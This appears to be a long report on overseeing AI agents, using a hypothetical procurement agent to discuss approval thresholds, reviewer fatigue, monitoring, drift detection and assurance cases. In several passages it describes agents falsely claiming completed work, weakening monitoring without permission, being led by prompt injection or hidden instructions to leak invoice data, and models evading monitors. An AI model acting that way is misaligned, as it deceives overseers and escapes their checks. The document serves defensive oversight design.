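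| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Attractive to attackers | Poor once money has left | Agent has no access |

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes a similar system at Dayos, the Singapore company whose agent handles IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, subject to biweekly audits. For moderately severe problems it proposes a fix and waits for approval, and it cannot change permissions. Dayos treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but an impostor could request one, so a classification should consider attacks as well as mistakes.

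ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that misreads an invoice may also misjudge whether the invoice needs checking, and an attacker could use prompt injection to tell it that a payment is routine.

*Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, has the agent adapt to how a developer responds, so that it interrupts less often but still raises important decisions. This could save time, but a tired reviewer who approves everything would teach the agent to stop asking. A safer design would let the agent request extra approvals but never remove a required one. *Hedwig* favours enforcing levels of autonomy in software over relying only on the model to interpret them.

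### What it is worth to review payments

The classification can be turned into a calculation. Reviewing an action saves money on average if:

c × p × L > t × w

Here c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, p is the probability of an error, L is the otherwise unrecoverable loss, t is the time per review, and w is the cost of that time. L reflects impact and reversibility.

Suppose a well-designed approval screen cuts the time for a check from three minutes to two, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments. If the organisation would otherwise recover nothing, a month of reviews has these results:

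| Payments reviewed | Time | Value of wrong payments | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 above $10,000 | 6.7 hours | $6,000 | $4,800 | $720 |
| 9,800 of $10,000 or less | 327 hours | $9,000 | $7,200 | $22 |

At $40 an hour, reviewing the large payments costs about $270 and is clearly worthwhile. Reviewing the small ones costs about $13,000 and prevents a loss of $7,200. If the organisation would have recovered half the money anyway, the benefits of review halve, and the case for reviewing small payments is even weaker.

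Fatigue weakens the case for reviewing every payment. Suppose employees who review only the large payments catch 80% of errors, but those who review all 10,000 payments catch 20%. The full review then prevents $3,000 of losses a month and takes 333 hours, while the review of large payments prevents $4,800 and takes under seven. The extra work increases losses because tired reviewers miss more of the errors in large payments. The full review prevents more loss only if its catch rate stays above 32%.

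The $22 an hour is an average, and some of the smaller payments are more worthwhile to check than others. With an 80% catch rate and no other recovery, a two-minute check breaks even on a payment of about $1,670, so a $9,000 payment is worth checking but a $200 payment is not. The operator could also direct reviewers to doubtful invoices. If software could pick out 500 small payments that contained half the errors by value, reviewing them would take 17 hours and prevent $3,600 in losses, or about $216 an hour.

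Averages are most misleading for attacks. An attacker who controls an established supplier's account and knows about the $10,000 gate could send 100 payments of $9,900 in one day. The $990,000 total would stay within the $1 million daily cap and equal five and a half years of ordinary wrong payments. At a 1 in 500 chance each month, this attack would add only about $2,000 to the average monthly loss, but a small company might not survive the attack. The gate should therefore apply to the total paid to a supplier each day as well as to single payments.

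### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed usage data concern software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

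Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to provide missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked.

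In the sample of customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't, so 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%), although more can probably go wrong in complex tasks.

By August, Anthropic had evidence that approvals often provide little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were harmless.

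In a controlled experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

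The people blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. An accounts clerk responsible for a $30,000 payment would probably take more care. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The agent also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

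### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which automated aids occasionally failed to raise an alert. Participants with the aids missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for participants without them. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

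Better information reduces these errors but takes more time to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions lead it to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

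The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests in areas that included procurement:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
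| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing more information accounted for most of the improvement. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and the two performed equally when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. With the best screen, reviewers stopped 76% of unsafe requests, close to the 80% used in the payment calculation. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 of the procurement agent's payments. Reviewers who almost never see an error are likely to catch a smaller share, so 80% is optimistic.

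In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not detect. They resolved 28 of the 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the work is correct.

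Skill in the task mattered more than experience with agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. By the same logic, an operator should have an experienced accounts clerk approve payments, even if a colleague knows more about AI.

Operators could try to reduce the number of approval requests by having people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who approved each action individually let through about 40% of the excessive ones, while those who first wrote rules for categories such as spending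 and deletion let through about 60%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later, and they approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Advance rules save attention only when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, as a ban on editing bank details does.

Reviewers' habits can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 reviewers. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more. The fall in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

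### Checking the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly. It suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low rejection rate or a short response time may mean reviewers are approving actions without thinking. IMDA also recommends training reviewers on common agent failures, keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, and sometimes requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions.

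The procurement agent makes a wrong payment above $10,000 only once in five months, so even an excellent reviewer would reject almost nothing. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of careless review, and response times are more useful. If a proper check takes two minutes and a reviewer approves 40 payments in four minutes, the reviewer cannot have read the invoices.

Planting errors gives a more direct measure. Hsu and colleagues propose giving reviewers materially incorrect requests and having the system block any they approve before it takes effect. The procurement agent's operator could add ten fake invoices a month to the 200 large payments. A reviewer who caught eight of the ten in the first month could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. After a year and 120 fake invoices, the operator would know the rate to within about seven percentage points. Frequent planted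 errors also help keep reviewers alert, which is a benefit but may make the measured rate higher than it would be without them.

Hsu and colleagues' argument implies that if reviewers miss too many planted errors, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. The operator should then reduce the number of requests, give reviewers more time or withdraw the permission that depended on their approval. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else examine long runs of approvals.

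*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents can erode the skills that supervision requires. It draws on the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators with less practice for the moments when they have to intervene. Besides rotation, the paper recommends training people to recognise fatigue and preserving their skill in the underlying work. The monthly practice that keeps clerks ready for an outage would also help them recognise a wrong payment.

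### Widening an agent's autonomy in steps

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates and taking some away after failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only after an agent has demonstrated its reliability. The growth of automatic approval in Claude Code differs because individual users can relax the checks out of habit or impatience.

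GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released coding assistants in phases. In the first phase, according to Rajah & Tann, it limited the assistants to its own employees and low-risk systems and barred connections to external tools. It used this phase to set up central logging, test the assistants against attacks and reduce the mental load on the people approving their actions.

A plan for the procurement agent could have three steps:

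| Step | What the agent can do alone | Evidence required to enter | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Prepare payments for staff to release | All payment controls pass their tests, and staff have rehearsed stopping the agent | An attempt at a forbidden action suspends the agent |
| Small payments | Pay established suppliers up to $1,000 | No more than ten errors in 10,000 drafts, and none involving an unapproved account | More than one wrong payment in a week, or an unexplained gap between the log and bank records |
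| Ordinary payments | Pay established suppliers up to $10,000 | Three months of small payments within the error limit, with staff recovering most of the money from errors | 15 or more errors in a month, or a payment to an unapproved account |

Payments above $10,000 and first payments to new accounts need approval at every step. Success with small payments is weak evidence about large ones, because large payments attract more determined fraud.

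If staff find ten errors in 10,000 drafts, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1.7 in 1,000, assuming errors are independent and staff find them all. Tired reviewers will miss some, so the operator should wait for supplier statements before counting errors. Checking 10,000 drafts also takes 333 hours. An operator that starts with a tenth of its payments needs 33 hours a month, but takes ten months to gather the same evidence.

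The limit of 15 errors a month is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. If the agent still averages ten errors a month, it will reach 15 or more by chance about once a year. If its error rate doubles, it will reach the limit in the first month about nine times out of ten. With a limit of 20, there would be almost no false alarms, but a doubled error rate would go undetected in nearly half of months.

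A named employee should approve each increase in an agent's autonomy, while software can reduce it immediately. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Before restoring the permissions, the employee should know what caused the failure and have evidence that the fix works. When the agent gets a new model, the operator should return the agent to an earlier step until the relevant tests have been repeated.

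### When people cannot check everything

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. Anthropic argues against laws that require people to approve every action, because such rules would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Approvals for the procurement agent would take 333 hours a month, two thirds of the 500 hours the agent saves.

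The opposing view is that an organisation should not give an agent a task that nobody can supervise properly. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an article from a professional society for operations research, points out that organisations adopt agents specifically to remove the human bottleneck. A company that promises careful human review therefore contradicts itself if it also expects to save the reviewers' time. The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks reflects a similar concern.

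The right view depends on what protects people if a reviewer is absent or inattentive. An operator can reasonably let an agent make small payments to established suppliers without approving each one, because a cap limits the loss and staff can usually recover the money.

Hiring is a harder case because no spending cap or refund would protect a qualified applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected, and the applicant might never learn of the mistake. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. If an employer received 10,000 applications, however, its recruiters might approve an agent's rejections without reading them. When recruiters can't review rejections carefully, the employer has a good reason not to let the agent reject people, though it could still use the agent to schedule interviews.

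## Monitoring agents in operation

People cannot approve all 10,000 of the procurement agent's monthly payments, so the operator needs another way to notice when one goes wrong. Monitoring means examining an agent's work while the agent is in use, soon enough to act on the results. Logging only stores records, which may help staff recover money after a supplier complains but give no warning if nobody reads them before then. Testers choose the inputs and usually know the right answers, whereas a monitor has to judge whatever work arrives. An audit checks whether the controls, including the monitoring, worked over a past period as the organisation claimed.

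*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring more broadly, as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. The experts consulted for the paper were still asking how monitoring differs from an audit. The narrower definition is more useful to an operator because it includes a deadline.

### From event to intervention

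After something goes wrong, four things have to happen before the damage stops. A system records the event, a monitor raises an alert, someone judges whether the alert is real, and someone intervenes. In the earlier example of an attack without a spending cap, the procurement agent lost $3 million in 30 minutes. That time could divide up as follows:

| Step | Time taken | Money lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
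| The payment system records the first payment | 1 second | About $1,700 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 1 minute | $100,000 |
| An employee opens the alert and decides it is real | 20 minutes | $2 million |
| Staff revoke the agent's access and the payments stop | 9 minutes | $900,000 |

The slowest step accounts for most of the loss. Making the monitor twice as fast would save $50,000, while opening the alert after 10 minutes instead of 20 would save $1 million. If software paused the agent as soon as the alert appeared, the loss would be about $100,000. A false alarm would then only delay a few payments until an employee restarted the agent. In AISI's July incident, noticing the problem took far longer than containing it.

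A correct alert can still come too late to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, gives a monitor no credit for prevention if it intervenes after the last preventable action. To stop the procurement agent from emailing confidential prices, a monitor has to check the email before it is sent. It can stop a payment scheduled for the 4 p.m. batch at any time before 4 p.m.

Deciding when to interrupt an agent that is merely struggling is harder. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) compares automatic triggers for interrupting a coding agent with people's judgements of when to interrupt it. Thresholds meant to detect trouble fired on 39% to 83% of actions, because the agents' measured state never recovered after they ran into difficulty. The paper also concludes that people's judgements are unreliable. An operator should therefore tie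 interruptions to definite events, such as a request to pay an unapproved account.

### What to record

A monitor can only examine what the system records. For the procurement agent, a useful record covers seven things:

| Record | What it should contain | What staff can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text in force, its version and who changed it | Whether the agent broke an instruction or followed a bad one |
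| Sources read | Each invoice, email and database entry, with its version | Where a false account number came from |
| Tool calls | Each request, its inputs, and whether the checks allowed it | What the agent tried to do, including what the payment system refused |
| Permission changes | The old and new access, and who granted it | When the agent gained access it did not need |
| Memory changes | What the agent stored, when and from which source | Which later decisions relied on a false entry |
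| Delegation | Which agent asked for the work, and on whose authority | Who started a chain of actions |
| Outcomes | Records from the bank and the warehouse | Whether the payment or delivery took place |

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend recording most of these, and warn that tools may operate outside a monitor's coverage. If the agent uses a vendor's currency converter, for example, the operator may see the request and the answer but not what the converter did in between.

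An agent's data sources need version numbers because they can change without anyone touching the agent. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a legal agent that cites invalid authorities after a faulty update fills its database with outdated case law. Nobody notices because nobody tracks the database's version. The paper suggests an immediate alert if, say, 80% of the material an agent retrieves suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

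Memory entries need a source and a date because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant one during an ordinary session that ends long before the entry has any effect. A monitor that examined each session separately could miss the connection between the entry and its effect.

Records of outcomes should come from systems other than the agent, because agents often report success wrongly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer service runs by agents from eight model families. In 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed the work. It might announce a refund that the database did not show. The share was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, so other differences between the tasks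 may explain part of the gap.

### Rules, baselines and AI models

A fixed rule raises an alert when a specified condition is met. A statistical baseline describes an agent's normal work so that software can flag departures from it. An AI model can read the record of the agent's actions and assess it, much as a human reviewer would.

| | Fixed rule | Statistical baseline | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
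| Example | Alert on any payment to an account less than 30 days old | Alert when the agent refers far fewer invoices to staff than usual | Judge whether an email reveals a competitor's prices |
| Speed | Almost immediate | About a millisecond per run for a simple detector | From under a tenth of a second to several seconds |
| Cost | Very low | Low, but needs examples of past work | Highest per check |
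| Typical errors | Misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for, and flags harmless matches | Flags unusual but legitimate work, and misses harmful work that looks normal | Accepts confident wording, and misjudges what a person authorised |

Rules work best for checking exact facts, such as an amount or an account's age, and are poor at detecting suspicious patterns in varied work. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for agents that exceed their authority. A set of pattern rules caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the good ones, while an AI model caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones.

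Advani found the opposite for false claims of success. When each monitor could flag 10% of the runs, a simple statistical detector based on word frequencies caught 72% of the false claims, and the best AI model caught 13%. The detector took about one millisecond per run and the model about four seconds. The AI models tended to accept confident closing messages as true, even when their instructions included the full task specification.

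The two results are consistent because the monitors checked different things. A record of an agent's actions often contains enough information to judge whether an action was forbidden, but whether a task succeeded depends on the final state of a database, which the monitor may not see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the same difficulty with an AI model that classified 99% of runs as failures. For the procurement agent, ordinary software should compare each reported payment with the bank's records, and an AI model should judge only questions that need interpretation.

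Statistical detectors have a different weakness: their performance depends on the setting. When Advani trained the detector on airline tasks and used it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its performance fell sharply. It recovered much of the loss with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. An operator should therefore expect to label some of its own records before relying on a detector it has bought.

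Naagarajan and Streif built a baseline that needs no examples of failure. It measures how far a model's internal activity differs from its activity in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed run as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the text of the run scored 55%. Most operators buy access to a model without seeing its internal activity, so they could use only the text-only version.

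An AI monitor also needs precise rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models and found that stating a policy's boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. For example, "flag any payment to an account that differs from the one on the purchase order" is a better rule than "flag suspicious payments" because it specifies which payments to flag. The study's 1.43 million model calls cost about $944. At that price, checking ten actions for each of the procurement agent's 10,000 monthly payments would cost about $66.

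### How many alerts are real

The payment rule discussed earlier, which catches 90% of the procurement agent's wrong payments and flags 1% of the valid ones, produces about 109 alerts a month, of which only nine (8%) are real. For any monitor, if c is the share of bad actions it catches, f the share of good actions it flags and p the share of all actions that are bad, the share of alerts that are real is:

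c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The share of a monitor's alerts that are right depends heavily on p, the share of runs that are bad. In *StepShield*, where 8.1% of the runs were bad, the AI monitor was right in about 60% of its alerts. With the same error rates, it would be right in fewer than 2% if one payment in 1,000 were bad. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that one of their monitors, which flags 10% of good runs, would be right in 25% of its alerts if one run in 20 failed and in 6% if one in 100 did. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

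Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to make alerts more reliable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the real sessions it examined, and seriously oversold their work in 1.8%. At a rate of 1.9%, a monitor that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions would be right in about 64% of its alerts.

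An operator can reduce false alerts by adding a second check or by monitoring only the riskiest payments. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 payments, such as those to new accounts, include six of the ten wrong payments.

| Method | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real | Wrong payments missed | Review time at three minutes each |
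|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all payments | 109 | 9 | 8% | 1 | 5.4 hours |
| With a second check | 18 | 8.1 | 45% | 1.9 | 0.9 hours |
| One monitor, riskiest 1,000 payments | 15 | 5.4 | 35% | 4.6 | 0.8 hours |
| Riskiest 1,000, with a second check | 6 | 4.9 | 83% | 5.1 | 0.3 hours |

The method with the most reliable alerts misses half the wrong payments. The second check on all payments saves about $180 a month in reviewers' time, at $40 an hour, but lets through another 0.9 wrong payments, worth about $1,350. The operator should accept the 109 alerts on these figures.

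That changes if the monitor examines each of the ten actions behind a payment separately, because it would then raise about 1,000 false alerts a month. Reviewing them would take 50 hours, so a second check would save more than it lost. Monitoring only the riskiest payments would also save money, but only if the additional wrong payments it missed averaged less than $500. Reviewer fatigue is another reason to reduce false alerts. If reviewers recognise 70% of the real problems among 109 alerts but 90% among 18, they stop 7.3 wrong payments with the second check and 6.3 without it.

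*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for security agents, recommends choosing a monitor's settings according to how serious each kind of error would be. A missed violation allows harm to occur, while a false alarm usually only takes up a reviewer's time. An operator could therefore use a strict setting for new bank accounts and a looser one for calendar entries.

### Measurements from a working monitor

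Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a classifier that checks Claude Code's actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives only a yes or no and tends towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same AI model examines the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

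The company tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. A second check of this kind can dismiss alerts but cannot find actions the first stage missed.

With those error rates, the fast filter alone would raise about 860 alerts a month on the procurement agent's payments. The two stages together would raise about 48, of which eight would be real. Anthropic's estimate of the miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A monitor for payments could similarly mistake approval of one invoice for approval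 of another.

Harder cases give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The monitor missed 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the 111 permitted ones. BestHub is a secondary source, and an AI model made the initial judgements, though people verified them. Still, the difference from Anthropic's 17% suggests that an error rate published for one kind of work may not apply to another.

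To estimate its monitor's error rate, an operator needs cases with known answers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitor built for production use, notes that the share of actions a monitor blocks is not an estimate of its errors. For the procurement agent, staff can plant fake payments, as they do to check reviewers. They should still sample unflagged payments, because planted errors cover only the problems somebody has thought of. Some models can also evade monitors, so a month without alerts does not prove that nothing went wrong.

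### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour, or in its surroundings, that makes earlier evidence about the agent less relevant. Drift may produce no error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites reports from March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums revealed the change after about 168 hours, and no production monitor had raised an alert.

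Running the same test invoices at intervals, which can expose a vendor's unannounced changes, also gives a simple measure of drift: the share of outcomes that change. *RADE* (2026) expresses this as:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t of the system chooses for case x, such as paying an invoice or referring it to a person. If 12 of 200 stored invoices get a different outcome after an update, D is 6%. The update may have improved the agent, so someone has to read the 12 cases. D also misses some errors, because the outcome counts as unchanged if both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays the wrong amount.

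Stored cases cannot reveal a change in the real invoices, so the operator also needs to monitor live work. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this task to change-point detection, a branch of statistics for detecting changes quickly without too many false alarms.

Suppose the procurement agent normally refers 5% of its invoices to staff, or about 23 a day. After a silent update it refers 3%, or about 14 a day, and settles the other nine itself. Each day, software subtracts the number of referrals from 18 and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. The daily result is normally about −5, so the total stays near zero. After the update the result is about 4, so the total rises. If the software raises an alert when the total reaches 10, it will detect the change in about three working days on average,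 with less than one false alarm a year. With a monthly review, the agent could settle about 200 doubtful invoices before anyone noticed the change.

An alert of this kind does not identify the cause. Referrals may have fallen because a large supplier adopted a clearer invoice format, which would be good news.

Published tests of drift detection often use changes that are easy to detect. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor correctly separated seven simulated agents with artificial drift from ten without it, using 100 runs of each. The drifted agents scored at least three times the alarm threshold, but real drift could be much smaller.

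The baseline also becomes outdated. When Naagarajan and Streif made an agent's choices more random, their monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones 79% of the time, down from 82%. Rebuilding the baseline from the changed agent's successful runs recovered most of the loss. After a planned update, an operator should confirm that the agent still passes its tests before treating its new behaviour as normal.

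### NIST's consultation on monitoring

Rao and colleagues carried out the broadest review of these problems for CAISI, NIST's AI centre. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal officials and outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories, which could apply to the procurement agent as follows:

| Category | Example |
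|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still match invoices correctly? |
| Operational | Are the agent and its connection to the bank available? |
| Human factors | Do clerks understand its payment requests? |
| Security | Is someone trying to manipulate it? |
| Compliance | Does it keep records for as long as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do its decisions harm small suppliers as a group? |

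Participants said that monitoring methods lack trusted standards and that baselines and alert thresholds are hard to set. Monitors often have no correct answers to compare with an agent's work, and the relevant logs may be scattered across several systems. The main barrier specific to security was the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. Participants also reported shortages of money and qualified staff.

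Several basic questions remained open, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how to divide the work between software and people. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may be neglecting something that practitioners worry about. The reverse was true of security.

The report collects expert views and does not measure how well monitoring works. Operators can use it to look for gaps in their monitoring plans, but not to choose which monitor to buy.

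### Privacy, volume and delay

Recording everything an agent reads can create a new store of sensitive information. The procurement agent's invoices might include a clinic's bill that names an employee. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activity can identify people even without names.

*Persona Guardrail* routinely keeps identifiers and totals, and keeps the text of requests and answers only for a sample. It removes or reduces sensitive details in that text, restricts access to it and deletes it after a set period. This protects privacy, but investigators may later need a document that nobody kept. The procurement agent's operator could keep the full text for 90 days and let staff open it only to investigate an alert or incident. The operator could keep tool calls and bank records for longer, in case of disputes with suppliers.

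The agent's logs are harder to review than to store. If the agent reads 10,000 words before each of its 100,000 monthly actions, the full text comes to a billion words a month, much of it repeated. This takes up about six gigabytes, which costs little to store. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that the volume and loose structure of agents' logs make useful signals hard to extract. Storing each invoice once and referring to it by number would remove much of the repetition without losing evidence.

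Delay depends on where the operator places a check. If an AI model takes four seconds to check an action and the agent waits for it before each of its ten actions, each payment takes 40 seconds longer, which adds up to 111 hours a month across all payments. Checking only the final payment request adds four seconds, which hardly matters if the payment then waits for the afternoon batch. Some monitors are faster. *Persona Guardrail* completed 90% of its checks in under a tenth of a second, though the slowest 1% took longer than that under heavier load.

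### Returning incidents to design

Suppose the monitor finds that the agent has paid an invoice twice because one copy came by email and the other through the purchasing portal. Staff recover the money and could close the case. The same fault would remain, however, so the operator should also make these changes:

1. The analyst adds the cause to the hazard analysis, using a method such as CAST for a serious incident.
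2. Developers change the duplicate check so that it compares the supplier's own invoice number.
3. Testers add the two copies to the tests that every new version must pass.
4. Staff search earlier payments for the same fault.
5. The monitor's owner finds out why the alert came after the payment and not before.

Each change needs a named owner and a date. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what should happen after a monitor detects an anomaly, or who had the authority to act.

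Developers can use past incidents to test a monitor, as Anthropic did. The company keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, such as deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. It took the 52 dangerous actions in its test from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Refused actions deserve attention even though they do no harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend prioritizing cases where a safeguard activated or a reviewer denied a request. If the payment system blocks 14 payments to unapproved accounts in a week, the control has worked, but something is still causing the agent to request them.

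An incident log contains only the failures that somebody noticed. Rao and colleagues report that participants were concerned about the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is easiest to find. An operator that learned only from its alerts would keep improving its defences against familiar failures. Supplier complaints, bank reconciliations and random samples can reveal failures that the alerts miss.

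Some causes lie with the vendor, which needs to know about a fault to fix it. The workshop participants saw few incentives to report incidents and were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident-reporting laws don't require most operators of agents like this one to report, so the operator should agree on a contact and a response time in its contract with the vendor.

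## What lifecycle assurance cannot establish

The procurement agent's operator now has test results, a list of components, drill times and months of monitoring records, but someone still has to decide whether they justify letting the agent pay suppliers. In other industries, engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, a written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write one since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Mirto and colleagues found that research on regulating agents also relies mainly on assurance cases and analysis of the rules themselves.

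### A case for the procurement agent

An assurance case starts with a claim specific enough that it could turn out to be false. For example, an operator might claim that no single failure of its agent will cost more than $1 million over the next 90 days. The operator specifies the context in which the claim applies, which here is the agent's present model and permissions and the payment system it uses. The argument divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and the operator gives evidence for each. The case also records defeaters, which are reasons a smaller claim might be false.

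| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system sends at most $1 million a day at the agent's request | Code inspection, tests on either side of the limit | The agent may have another route to the bank |
| Staff stop the agent on the day a series of wrong payments begins | A timed rehearsal, alerts on planted payments | Fraudulent payments may look ordinary until a supplier complains |
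| The system stays as tested | Component list, daily test invoices | A vendor may make a change that the test invoices do not reveal |
| Only wrong payments could cause a loss this large | Hazard analysis | The agent could email confidential prices and expose the organisation to a lawsuit |

The second claim is the weakest. The cap limits the loss per day, so if nobody notices an attack until the second day, the loss can reach $2 million. The rehearsal measured how quickly staff can stop the agent after someone gives the order, so it isn't evidence that anyone will notice an attack. The operator could have ordinary software compare each day's payments with purchase orders and warehouse records, and hold the next day's payments if they don't match. The operator could then test this check with planted payments. Otherwise, the operator should claim only that losses will stay below $1 million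 a day.

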